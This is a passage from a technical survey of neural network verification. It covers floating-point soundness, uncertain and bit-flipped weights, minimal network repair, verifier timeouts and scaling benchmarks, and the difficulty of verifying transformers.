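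The experiment shows what a malicious supplier could hide, but not how often rounding breaks a proof about an ordinary network.

### Are ordinary networks affected?

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) compares ordinary and manipulated networks using an existing exact-arithmetic certifier (a program that proves local robustness). On three normally trained image networks, Murray found false certificates only for input changes between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, which are too small to matter in practice. For changes of the usual sizes, Murray searched around the certified test images and found no false certificates.

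Murray then added a constant of one million to every neuron in the digit network's last hidden layer and cancelled it in the output layer, much as in the altered running example. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, at least 24 of them falsely. Similar changes produced at least 204 false certificates for a network that classifies clothing and 370 for a CIFAR-10 network.

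Counterexamples from ordinary networks also tend to remain valid when the networks are implemented in real code. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, translated networks from two VNN-COMP benchmarks into C programs and reproduced a violation for 206 of the 208 constraints that verifiers had found to be broken.

Rounding matters mainly when a result is very close to the limit, when the number format is coarse, or when someone may have tampered with the weights.

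### Bounds that allow for rounding

One remedy is to make the verifier's bounds cover rounding errors in the deployed network as well as in the verifier. This works if the verifier uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules as the deployed network. Rounding the bounds outward widens them, so the verifier proves less. A convolution algorithm such as Winograd may need a different analysis.

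According to Ladner and colleagues, the developers of PyRAT, one of the tools in VNN-COMP 2026, describe it as floating-point sound on a CPU. PyRAT can also use a GPU for speed, but that description doesn't cover GPU use. Szász and colleagues did not test PyRAT.

### A safety margin

Proving slightly more than necessary is simpler, but Jia and Rinard warn that a guessed margin guarantees nothing, because the rounding error may be larger. For example, a user who proves robustness for changes of up to 0.1 and claims it only up to 0.09999 may still be wrong. In the altered running example, a solver can prove that y is at most 1, which is 0.5 below the limit, but the deployed network still outputs 2.

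Murray calculates how large the margin has to be. The method starts from a *Lipschitz constant* L, which limits how fast the gap between two class scores can change as the input moves. If the input may move by a distance ε, the gap can shrink by at most L·ε. The method then adds two bounds on the rounding error, one for the original input and one for the worst input in the region:

*gap − L·ε − (error at the input + error in the region) > 0*

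If this holds for every rival class, the deployed network's decision stays the same. The error bounds cover any order of addition within a dot product, but they assume a particular number format.

The same idea applies to the "far apart" decision in the running example, which requires y > 0.5. At (0.9, 0.1), y is 0.3 above the threshold. L is √2, or about 1.41, so moving the input by 0.2 lowers y by at most 0.283, which leaves a margin of at least 0.017. The original network's rounding error is below 0.0000001, so the check passes. With the added constants, the error can reach about 1, so the check correctly fails.

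Murray measured the penalty for this on complete test sets, in single precision. The last column shows the results when the certifier also runs each input in double precision to measure the actual error.

| Network | Certified, ignoring rounding | Certified, allowing for rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
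| Particle physics | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Characters, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| Characters, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray had found and took only milliseconds per input. The CIFAR-10 network lost the most because the error bound grows with the size of the input, and CIFAR-10 inputs are large compared with the changes that the certificate has to cover. The 62-class character network has the same architecture but lost only about one percentage point.

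The method certified nothing in 16-bit precision. ERAN, an older verifier that also accounts for floating-point rounding, proved almost nothing on four of five networks, even in single precision.

### Modelling one implementation exactly

An SMT solver can also reason about the rounded operations. SMT-LIB has a theory of floating-point numbers, in which the first equation of the running example becomes `(= b1 (fp.sub RNE x1 x2))`. RNE means "round to nearest, ties to even", and nested brackets fix the order of additions in longer sums. Jia and Rinard note that solvers for neural networks avoid this theory because reasoning with it is too slow.

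Manino and colleagues tested a related approach, in which software verifiers check the network's C code directly. This can reveal faults that don't exist in exact arithmetic. For example, the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), always rises with x, but its single-precision version falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at about x = 15.000003.

In one test, eight software verifiers each received 912 queries with known answers, ranging from single functions to whole networks. They had 15 minutes of processor time per query. On average the tools answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly, and left the rest undecided. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also raised 121 false alarms. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. PeSCo produced ten false proofs.

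Most successes were on single functions and layers. On 296 queries about small control networks, with layers of 64 to 256 neurons, CBMC solved 80 and the other seven tools solved none. ESBMC solved only 16 of 96 queries about networks built from logic formulas, and none of those 16 had more than eight variables. The best tools in VNN-COMP 2026, which treat the numbers as real numbers, solved every query about such networks, with up to 100 variables.

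Newer versions have not steadily improved. ESBMC's 2025 version gave 231 correct answers and ten wrong ones, while the 2026 version gave 114 correct answers and no wrong ones.

Exact modelling also requires the deployed network to always compute in the same way. Some systems enforce this, but *TAO* (2025), which proposes a method for checking network computations across different hardware, notes that doing so reduces performance and requires engineering work.

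### Integer and binary networks

Integers add up to the same sum in any order, as long as every total fits in the format. Developers often convert, or *quantise*, a network's weights and activations to 8-bit integers to save memory and energy. A solver can represent each integer as a *bit-vector*, a fixed-length string of bits, and reproduce the machine's arithmetic exactly.

In the running example, we could store each input as a whole number of hundredths in an 8-bit integer, which ranges from −128 to 127. On the usual square, every difference lies between −100 and 100, so nothing overflows. If the inputs could run from −1 to 1, the difference at (1, −1) would be 200, which doesn't fit. On hardware that wraps around, 200 becomes −56 and −200 becomes 56, so the network outputs 0.56 instead of 2. This overflow would be included in a bit-vector query but not in a query about real numbers.

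Mixed-integer solvers can also handle quantised networks. For some *binary* networks, whose weights and activations take only two values, the whole query can be written as a Boolean formula for a SAT solver.

Checking a quantised network is no harder in the worst case than checking one with exact arithmetic. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) proves that the quantised problem is also NP-complete, even if the constraint refers to individual bits.

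They also correct a common misreading of a 2021 result, which seemed to place quantised networks in a harder class called PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. The harder result applies when the constraint refers to individual bits and the query gives a full-precision network and a separate number format to convert it to. The numbers can then be far longer than the query itself, because a width such as "1,000,000 bits" takes only a few characters to write. The problem is then PSPACE-complete for fixed-point formats and may be harder still for general floating-point formats.

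NP-completeness describes only how solving time grows in the worst case, so bit-vector solvers may still be slower than the best verifiers for real numbers. The software verifiers above also reason precisely about bits, and they had difficulty with small networks, although they were handling floating-point operations, which are more complicated than integer ones.

### What to report with an unsat answer

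Jia and Rinard recommend that verifiers which account for rounding state which implementations their results cover. Anyone who relies on an *unsat* answer needs the same information:

- **Precision:** the number format in the proof and in the deployed network, including any later quantisation.
- **Runtime:** the library and its version, the convolution algorithm, the batch size, and any optimisations that merge or reorder operations.
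- **Hardware:** the type of processor, and whether repeated runs give identical outputs.
- **Margin:** how far inside the limit the proven bound lies, and whether a proven bound on the rounding error fits within that distance.

For the running example, the report could read: "In exact arithmetic, y is at most 1 on the whole square. The deployed network runs in single precision on a CPU, one input at a time. Rounding changes y by less than 0.0000001, so the limit of 1.5 holds with a margin of more than 0.49." This statement applies only to the original network, not the version with the added constants, and it assumes that no bit in the stored weights has flipped.

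## What if the weights themselves can change?

So far every query has treated the weights as constants. Stored weights can change after a proof, though. Memory errors flip bits, analogue chips hold each weight only approximately, and engineers round weights to save space. Engineers may also change weights on purpose, to repair a network that breaks a constraint. This gives three different questions:

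| | What the solver looks for | What *sat* means |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | An input that breaks the constraint | The constraint fails |
| Weights that may drift | Permitted weights and an input that together break it | Some permitted change causes a violation |
| Repair | New weights for which every input meets it | A repair exists |

To model drift, let w be the weight from h1 to y in the running example, so y = w·h1 + h2, and let w differ from 1 by at most d. Since h1 and h2 are each at most 1 and never both positive, the largest possible output is 1 + d, at the input (1, 0). The property "y is at most 1.5" therefore holds exactly when d is at most 0.5. For d = 0.6 the query is satisfiable, and the counterexample now includes a weight as well as an input, such as w = 1.6 with the input (1, 0).

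Suppose we want to repair the network so that it satisfies "y is at most 0.6", which the original network breaks, and both output weights can change, so y = w1·h1 + w2·h2. The output is w1 at (1, 0) and w2 at (0, 1), so both weights must fall to 0.6 or less. This is also enough to satisfy the constraint on the rest of the square.

A repair query has the form "there exist weights such that for all inputs the constraint holds". In an ordinary query, negation turns "for all" into "there exists", but here it would swap the two and leave one "for all". The user wants the solver to find weights that work, so the query contains the constraint itself instead of its negation, and *sat* means that such weights exist.

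### Products of unknowns

If a weight w is unknown, the formula contains the product w·h1, which isn't linear. The product is 0 at w = 0.5 and h1 = 0, and 1.5 at w = 1.5 and h1 = 1. Halfway between these points, a linear expression would equal 0.75, but the product is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. In deeper networks, the unknown weights also multiply each other, so the output can contain terms like w1·w2·w3·x.

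Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves that letting the weights vary can make queries much harder, even for a network with only weighted sums and no activation functions. Queries about such a network are easy when the weights are fixed. When the weights may vary, the queries become as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. That problem defines the complexity class ∃ℝ, which contains NP and may be larger. Narrowing the range of each weight doesn't help, even if the ranges shrink as the network grows. Wurm concludes that verifiers can't just add the weights as variables to their mixed-integer encodings, and that no other mixed-integer encoding of reasonable size exists unless ∃ℝ equals NP.

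The proof needs weights that the network uses in two places, as convolutions do. If each weight appears only once and varies independently, there is a way round the product. In the running example, replace w·h1 with a new variable p and require:

*(1 − d)·h1 ≤ p ≤ (1 + d)·h1*

Since d is a known number, both inequalities are linear. The substitution is also exact, because h1 is never negative and any p in this range corresponds to the permitted weight p/h1 (if h1 is 0, so is p). If a value could be negative, the solver would first split the problem into negative and nonnegative cases. Wurm lists the case where each weight is used only once as open, but this substitution appears to place it in NP. If a network uses one weight in several places, the substitution is only a relaxation. *Unsat* is still reliable, but a counterexample may be spurious because it can give the same weight different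 values in different places.

The product also disappears if the input is fixed. At (0.9, 0.1), h1 = 0.8, so y = 0.8·w, which is linear in w. This works for any finite list of inputs as long as only one layer changes, because the values entering that layer are known numbers. Later layers may contain ReLUs, but a verifier can handle those in the usual way. If two layers change, the problem becomes nonlinear again because unknown weights multiply each other.

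### Small errors in many weights

*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version of NNV that supports this kind of uncertainty through a component called ModelStar. NNV calculates the set of values each layer can produce and writes it as a centre plus multiples of direction vectors, with linear limits on the multiples. In ModelStar, some directions come from the uncertain weights. In the running example at (0.9, 0.1), with w within 0.5 of 1, the set is y = 0.8 + 0.8·α with α between −0.5 and 0.5, so y lies between 0.4 and 1.2.

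For a single input and a single uncertain layer, ModelStar calculates the exact set of possible values for that layer. When several layers are uncertain, it calculates a larger set that contains every possible value.

The main test used a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 256 to 1,024 neurons. Tumlin and colleagues let all the weights in one layer vary by 0.05% to 0.4% of that layer's weight range, which corresponds to rounding them to between 10 and 7 bits. When the fourth layer's weights could vary by 0.2% (8 bits), ModelStar proved the classification safe for 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an older method. ModelStar left the other 31 undecided because its sets become too loose in later layers.

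ModelStar can probably express more than the comparison shows, since it can give each weight its own range and the older methods can't. But wide layers, or several layers with uncertain weights, slow it down considerably. ModelStar also covers only the rounding of the weights, not the fixed-point arithmetic that a compressed network may use when it runs.

There is little independent evidence on tools that handle uncertain weights. VNN-COMP, the neural network verification competition, doesn't test them, because Ladner and colleagues define each of its queries by a given network, a property and a time limit.

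### Flipped bits

A bit flip can change a weight far more than rounding does. For example, flipping the first bit of an 8-bit weight of 85 changes it to −43 (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*). In a Rowhammer attack, the attacker causes such flips by repeatedly accessing rows of a memory chip until electrical leakage changes bits in the neighbouring rows.

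To store the running example in their format, we multiply each weight and bias by 127 and save the result as an 8-bit integer. No single flip in a weight can break "y is at most 1.5". The weights of 1 are stored as 127, the largest possible value, so a flip can only lower them. Flips that weaken a weight of −1 raise the output to at most about 1.008. But a flip in a bias can break the limit. A bias of 0 is stored as 00000000, and flipping the second bit gives 64, or about 0.504 after dividing by 127. If this happens to the output bias, y is about 1.504 at (1, 0). The same flip in either hidden bias also breaks the limit, so three of the 72 possible single flips do.

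Zhang and colleagues' tool, BFAVerifier, takes one parameter (a weight or bias) at a time and replaces it with a range that covers all its possible flipped values. It then calculates bounds on the network's output. If the bounds are too loose, it halves the range and tries each part. For the output bias in our example, it could prove that every value up to 32 is safe, but not 64.

Any remaining parameters go into a mixed-integer query, with one 0/1 variable for each flipped value. Exactly one of these variables must be 1, so only one parameter changes. The query still multiplies unknowns, but the product of a 0/1 variable and a bounded number can be written with linear inequalities, much like the ReLU encoding with the constant M. The finite list of values therefore avoids the difficulty Wurm describes. Zhang and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete. Their query is unsatisfiable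 exactly when the network tolerates every permitted flip.

BFAVerifier decided all 2,160 queries about small digit-recognition networks. It also decided 147 of 165 queries about retrained, 8-bit versions of the aircraft networks, with a limit of one hour per query. These 165 queries covered 55 combinations of network and constraint, each checked with up to one, two and four bit flips in a single parameter. The constraint held in all 55 combinations before any bits flipped. In 133 of the 147 decided queries, some permitted change to one parameter broke the constraint, and in the other 14, none did.

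Those results don't fit the paper's summary that most networks in its benchmark could be proved free of such attacks. Two larger digit networks, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, did much better. They tolerated the flips in 612 of 720 queries and failed in 20, and the other 88 queries timed out.

Even for the aircraft networks, BFAVerifier proved at least 98% of the parameters safe on average for each constraint. Engineers could therefore add error correction only to the few remaining parameters, which might be dangerous.

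The results apply to weights stored as integers. In 32-bit floating point, flipping one exponent bit can turn 0.078125 into 1.25 × 2¹²⁴, or the running example's weight of 1 into infinity. Zhang and colleagues consider networks with floating-point weights so vulnerable that it makes more sense to look for attacks than to try to prove that none exist.

### Finding a small repair

Deliberate changes to the weights can start from counterexamples. Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, showed how an ordinary verifier can search for them. They fix the faulty inputs, allow changes to one layer, and build a new network whose inputs are the changes to the weights. If the running example's hidden weights may change, the input (1, 0) gives:

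*y = ReLU(1 + v1) + ReLU(−1 + v2)*

Here v1 and v2 are the changes to the two weights on x1. The verifier can search for values of v1 and v2 that make y at most 0.6, just as it normally searches for inputs. If several inputs are faulty, the query includes a copy of the changed network for each one. A binary search on the permitted size of the change then finds the smallest repair. If only the output layer changes and the size of a repair is its largest change to any one weight, the problem is a linear program.

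Correcting a network on a finite list of inputs doesn't guarantee that the constraint holds everywhere, so Goldberger and colleagues alternate between repairing the network and checking it. This is the same loop as retraining on counterexamples, except that a solver computes the new weights.

On one of the aircraft networks, the loop ran for several days and was stopped while the verifier was still checking the third modification. *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks (2021)* extended the approach to changes in several layers.

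### Separating the ReLUs from the weights

Changing an early weight can switch later ReLUs on or off, so the search usually needs a verifier instead of a linear program. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) avoid this by making two copies of the network. The first copy keeps the original weights and determines which ReLUs are active. The second copy uses that on/off pattern to calculate the output, and only its weights change. For any given input, the output is then linear in the weights of any one layer.

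This also removes the "for all" for some infinite sets of inputs. Because the first copy never changes, the regions in which each ReLU stays active or inactive don't move. Within each region the network is linear, so its largest output occurs at a corner. In the running example, the diagonal divides the square into two triangles whose corners are all corners of the square. The output is 0 at (0, 0) and (1, 1), w1 at (1, 0) and w2 at (0, 1). Checking those four points is enough to prove "y is at most 0.6" for the whole square.

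The number of regions can grow exponentially, so Sotoudeh and Thakur used this only on lines and two-dimensional slices. They repaired the same aircraft network as Goldberger and colleagues on ten slices, in 21 seconds. The repair is proved for those slices, but the original constraint covers a five-dimensional region, and the repaired network still broke it at 290 of 5,466 known violations outside the slices.

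### What an unsatisfiable repair query means

If a repair query is unsatisfiable, no change of the permitted kind meets the constraint. In the running example, if only w1 may change, the query is unsatisfiable. No value of w1 makes y at most 0.6 everywhere, because the output at (0, 1) is 1 whatever w1 is. If we may change any one number in the network, the query is satisfiable, since lowering the output bias from 0 to −0.4 brings the largest output down to 0.6.

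Sometimes the architecture prevents any choice of weights from meeting the constraint. If the network has no biases, its output at (0, 0) is 0 whatever the weights are, so no change to the weights can make y at least 0.1 on the whole square.

Proving that no change to one particular layer can repair a network does not rule out other repairs, as Sotoudeh and Thakur's largest experiment shows. They tried to correct SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters, on 752 photographs that such networks often misclassify. At first it got 18.6% of them right. Working on one layer at a time, they found a repair in seven of ten layers, proved that none existed in two, and ran out of time on one. Ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts all the layers by further training, also got all 752 photographs right.

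They also ruled out only repairs that leave the ReLUs' states unchanged. Suppose we want the running example to output at least 0.9 at (0.1, 0.9), where it now outputs 0.8, and we may change only the weights into the first hidden neuron. That neuron is inactive at this input, so in the two-copy network it contributes 0 whatever weights we choose. In an ordinary network, changing its weight on x2 from −1 to 0 would activate the neuron, which would then contribute 0.1 and raise the output to 0.9.

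A query can also fail because its author made the requirement stricter. The aircraft constraint allows either of two advisories, but a linear program can't express that "or". Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore required whichever of the two had scored better in the original network. They found a repair only in the last layer, but the looser constraint might have allowed one in the other layers.

If a query covers every permitted edit to the weights and finds none that corrects the network's output on a few inputs from the region, then no permitted edit can correct it on the whole region, which includes those inputs.

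The number format matters too. Wurm points out that repair tools often search over continuous weights and then round the result, which is a different problem from searching over the weights the format can store. In the running example, the single-precision number nearest to 0.6 is about 0.60000002, so storing the repaired weights breaks the constraint again. Aiming for 0.59 would avoid this.

### What a repair can break

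A repair can meet its constraint but break another that held before. Lowering the output bias to −0.4 changes only one number, but the running example then outputs −0.4 when its inputs are equal, which breaks "y is at least 0". Lowering both output weights to 0.6 changes two numbers but does less harm, because the output stays at 0 when the inputs are equal.

Goldberger and colleagues measured this kind of damage on a digit classifier trained with 100 *watermarks*, secret images with deliberately odd labels that let a vendor recognise a stolen network. They searched for the smallest change to the output layer that would remove one watermark. When they minimised the largest change to any weight, average accuracy on normal digits fell from 97% to 87%. When they minimised the total change, average accuracy fell only to 94%, but the worst case was 56%. Removing all 100 watermarks at once, while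 minimising the largest change to any weight, reduced accuracy to about 5%.

Sotoudeh and Thakur measure *drawdown*, the accuracy lost on inputs unrelated to the repair, and *generalisation*, the accuracy gained on similar inputs that the repair didn't include. The table compares their method with fine-tuning, in percentage points. The ranges come from different training settings.

| Repair | Drawdown, their method | Drawdown, fine-tuning | Generalisation, their method | Generalisation, fine-tuning |
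|---|---|---|---|---|
| 752 photographs | 5.3 | 13.4 to 15.4 | Not measured | Not measured |
| Digits in fog | 2.4 | 3.2 to 31.4 | 42.9 | 37.7 to 60.0 |
| Aircraft network | 0 | 11.9 | 94.7 | 96.0 |

Their method lost less accuracy each time, although the first two figures are for the layer with the smallest loss. On the foggy digits, the better fine-tuning setting lost only slightly more accuracy than their method and generalised much better. But it couldn't guarantee the right answer for every amount of fog between a clear image and a foggy one, which their method did for 100 pairs of images.

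The more recent *DeepProv (2025)* also measures repairs by accuracy both under attack and on normal inputs. On a digit classifier, changes across three layers raised accuracy under PGD attacks from 3.5% to 73.8% and lowered normal accuracy from 97.7% to 97.0%. Changing only the middle layer raised accuracy under attack to just 4.4% and lowered normal accuracy further, to 94.1%. These are test results, so a different attack could still succeed more often.

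A solver can prove a limit on how much a repair changes a network's outputs. The query contains the original and repaired networks, and the solver searches for an input on which their outputs differ by more than a chosen amount. For the running example with both output weights at 0.6, the difference is never more than 0.4. Any constraint proved for the old weights needs a new proof unless this limit is small enough to guarantee that the constraint still holds. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks (2023)* describes a way to speed up the new proof by using the original network's proof to guide the search on the updated one.

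## How large a network can be checked, and what does a timeout mean?

Verifiers can decide some queries about networks with more than 100 million parameters, but they time out on others about networks with fewer than 100,000. In the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN decided 94% of the 3,373 queries, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 violations. Nearly a third of the queries were about text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. α,β-CROWN decided all of those and 91% of the rest.

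In the results that Ladner and colleagues published, α,β-CROWN decided every query on 13 of the 24 benchmarks. Of the 209 queries it didn't decide correctly, 199 came from six benchmarks on image classifiers.

NeuralSAT, the entrant built on SMT methods, decided 2,637 queries and came fourth. It had come second a year earlier, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Both reports list the same version of its code, so the drop may be due more to new and improved rivals than to the SMT approach. Without its penalties, NeuralSAT would have come third. Marabou did not enter in either year.

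### What makes a query hard?

The number of parameters is a poor guide, as α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks show:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Queries | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, a photo classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 32 |
| Aircraft networks | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 |
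| Binary traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 45 | 36 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 |

The rates in the last column are not directly comparable. The CIFAR-100 and vision-transformer benchmarks exclude images for which simple bounds were enough for a proof, so only harder ones remain. The time limits also differ, with an average of 20 minutes per VGG16 query and 100 seconds per vision-transformer query.

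The size of the input region also affects how large a network can be checked. The VGG16 regions range from changes to a single pixel to changes to the whole image. If only one pixel varies, most values inside the network barely change, so the bounds stay tight despite VGG16's 138 million parameters. The lattice networks have only two inputs, and many of their weights are zero.

A better measure of difficulty is the number of *unstable* ReLUs, those that the bounds can't prove always active or always inactive in the region, since only these may need a split. In the running example, both ReLUs are unstable on the whole square. But if each input can move by at most 0.4 from (0.9, 0.1), x1 never falls below x2, so both ReLUs are stable and the query is purely linear. The three-neuron network that computes the same distance, y = 2·ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2), has only one unstable ReLU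 on the square, because x1 and x2 are never negative there.

Each unstable ReLU can double the number of cases, so a longer time limit may help less than you'd expect. If each further level of splits doubles the solving time, raising the limit from 100 to 1,000 seconds allows only about three more levels.

Memory also limits the size of network that can be checked, because the fastest verifiers keep the weights and the matrices for the bounds on one GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, tested a network with 4,096 inputs and a single hidden layer of 262,144 ReLUs, which has about a billion weights. Computing bounds for a batch of 2,048 inputs used nearly 27 GB of memory, more than the 24 GB on the competition's largest GPU.

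Dividing both kinds of matrix between two GPUs halved the memory each GPU needed. But in deeper networks this method uses cruder bounds for some layers, and on one network with six layers of 256 neurons the output bounds shifted by as much as 792. A second method, which divides only the stored weights, left the bounds unchanged and reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used it to complete a proof for the larger of the two CIFAR-100 networks.

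### What a timeout says

A timeout means that one tool, on one machine and with one encoding, didn't decide the query within the time limit. The constraint may or may not hold. Later results suggest that the aircraft queries that timed out in 2017 included both cases, since constraint 1 seems to hold on the four networks where it was undecided and constraint 7 seems to fail.

It helps to record why the tool stopped. A complete verifier that runs out of time might decide the query with a higher time limit. An incomplete verifier, which only calculates bounds and never splits the problem into cases, reports unknown when those bounds are too loose, and more time won't change that.

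When one verifier times out, another may still decide the query. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran eight complete verifiers with their default settings on local robustness queries about 79 image classifiers. Five of the verifiers ran on CPUs and three on GPUs. Of 2,500 queries about ReLU networks for handwritten digits, 1,913 were decided by at least one CPU verifier, but only 42 were decided by all five. Of 2,500 queries about ReLU networks for CIFAR-10 photographs, 972 were decided by at least one CPU verifier and none by all five. The GPU verifiers overlapped more in the queries they decided, but they also had different strengths.

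Timeouts also affect comparisons between networks. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers to be provably robust and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. In the table, an image counts as proved if the network classifies it correctly and the verifier proves that no permitted change alters the decision. A change of 2/255 means each colour value can move by up to two steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

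| Images and permitted change | Network | Accuracy | Proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

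The true share of robust images is between 66.04% and 72.62% for the standard network (first row) and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wide network (second row), depending on how the undecided queries would turn out. The standard network appears more robust by almost six percentage points if we count timeouts as failures, but the wide network appears more robust by two if we count them as passes. We can't tell from these results which network is more robust, so a report should give the proved, violated and undecided shares separately.

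Altogether, 2,994 of the 60,000 queries timed out. At 1,000 seconds each, those queries alone used about 35 days of computing time.

### The same behaviour in a harder form

A query can also time out because of how the network is written. The ReluSplitter benchmark, by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, uses this by turning stable ReLUs into unstable ones.

We can do something similar to the running example near (0.9, 0.1), with each input allowed to move by 0.1. In this region x1 − x2 lies between 0.6 and 1, so the first ReLU is always active, the second is always inactive, and y = x1 − x2. Now we add two ReLUs in front of the first one:

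- p = ReLU(x1 − x2 − 0.8)
- q = ReLU(0.8 − x1 + x2)
- h1 = ReLU(p − q + 0.8)

For any inputs, p − q equals x1 − x2 − 0.8, so h1 is the same as before. But p and q are both unstable in this region.

Suppose the constraint is that y exceeds x1 − x2 by at most 0.05. For the original network, the solver can prove this from the linear equations without any split. For the rewritten one, the triangle relaxation allows p = 0.1 and q = 0 at the input (0.9, 0.1), which gives y = 0.9 and exceeds x1 − x2 by 0.1. The solver therefore has to split on p or q before it can rule out a violation. One extra split adds little time, but rewriting many neurons this way could turn a quick proof into a timeout.

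The best tools decided all 120 ReluSplitter queries in 2026, while NeuralSAT decided 108 and NNV 57. The benchmark mixes original and rewritten networks, so these totals don't isolate the effect of the rewriting. The rewriting doesn't change a network's behaviour, so if a verifier decides the original query but times out on the rewritten one, the behaviour can't be the reason.

In theory, rewriting a network can also make it easier to check. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* describes results that extend universal approximation to verification by showing that a network has an approximation for which even simple interval bounds are precise enough. However, the construction is probably exponential in the size of the input domain.

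### Training networks that are easier to check

Certified training, which includes the verifier's bounds in the training objective, is a more practical way to get such a network. It favours weights that make the bounds tight, even if other weights would give more accurate outputs.

In the running example, the simplest interval bounds give y ≤ 2, which is too loose to prove the limit of 1.5. If training lowers both output weights from 1 to 0.75, the same calculation gives y ≤ 1.5 and proves the constraint without a split, but every output is now 25% too low. The original network already met the constraint, so this loss of accuracy only makes the proof easier.

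Kaulen's six classifiers show how much accuracy can be lost by training for robustness. Networks trained only for accuracy commonly classify more than 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The two networks trained to withstand changes of 2/255 classified about 84% and 85% correctly, and the two trained for changes of 8/255 only about 57%. The verifier left few queries undecided for the 8/255 networks, but it could prove robustness for only about 35% of the images.

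A little more accuracy can also make verification much harder. At 2/255 the wide network was about two percentage points more accurate than the standard one but had more than twice as many timeouts. The extra width made almost no difference to the timeouts at 8/255.

Kaulen turned 60 of these queries into a competition benchmark, deliberately including 18 that had timed out after 1,000 seconds. With an average limit of six minutes per query, α,β-CROWN decided 38 of the 60, Vibecheck 33 and NeuralSAT 20. Certified training therefore doesn't remove the need for a better verifier.

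### What an undecided query can still provide

A verifier that times out may already have proved something weaker than the user wanted. The simplest partial result is a bound on the output. In the running example, a crude tool that can't decide whether y exceeds 1.5 has still proved that y never exceeds 2. If an attack has also found an output of 0.8, the true maximum lies between 0.8 and 2. The upper bound may be enough if the rest of the system can tolerate an output of 2.

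The verifier may also have proved the constraint on part of the region. Suppose the crude tool cuts the square into four equal quarters. In the quarter where both inputs are at most 0.5, h1 and h2 are each at most 0.5, so y is at most 1. In the quarter where x1 is at least 0.5 and x2 is at most 0.5, the second ReLU is inactive and y is again at most 1. The same bound on y holds in the other two quarters by similar reasoning, so the tool can prove the limit of 1.5 on the whole square.

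If the solver proves the constraint on three quarters of the input region and then runs out of time, the constraint is undecided on the last quarter. The system could then fall back on a simpler controller whenever its inputs lie in that quarter. The network is not "75% safe", because most of the inputs that occur in practice might lie in the undecided quarter.

When checking robustness, the user can try a smaller perturbation. Robustness to it can be much quicker to prove, as in the 2017 aircraft tests, but the proof leaves robustness to larger perturbations undecided.

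If no proof is possible, sampling can support a statistical claim. NNV and its Python successor, n2v, do this with *conformal* methods, which use the results on sampled inputs to predict where the result on a new one will lie. In a simple version, we run the network on 999 random inputs from the region and note the largest output. If we draw one more input the same way, the chance that its output exceeds all the others is at most 1 in 1,000, since each of the 1,000 inputs is equally likely to give the largest output.

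Random sampling works for large networks because it only requires running them. But its guarantee is about random inputs, while an *unsat* answer covers every input. The constraint "y is at most 0.99" fails on 0.01% of the square, so all 999 samples would probably meet it. The statistical claim would then be correct even though some inputs violate the constraint. The guarantee also gives little protection against an attacker, who doesn't choose inputs at random.

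### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are harder to check than ReLU networks of the same size. They process text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. In a step called *attention*, the network calculates a score for each pair of positions in the sequence. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, which the network uses to average information from different positions.

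Each attention score is the dot product of two vectors that both depend on the input, and the attention weights computed from these scores then multiply other values that depend on the input. An SMT query about attention therefore contains products of unknowns, as well as the exponentials and division in softmax. Linear arithmetic can't express any of these exactly.

Relaxations lose information at each of these steps. Suppose attention averages two values between 0 and 1, with weights between 0.4 and 0.6. The average can't exceed 1 because the weights add up to 1. A verifier that bounds the two weights separately drops this constraint and gets an upper bound of 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. The next layer starts from this looser bound, so the errors can grow with depth.

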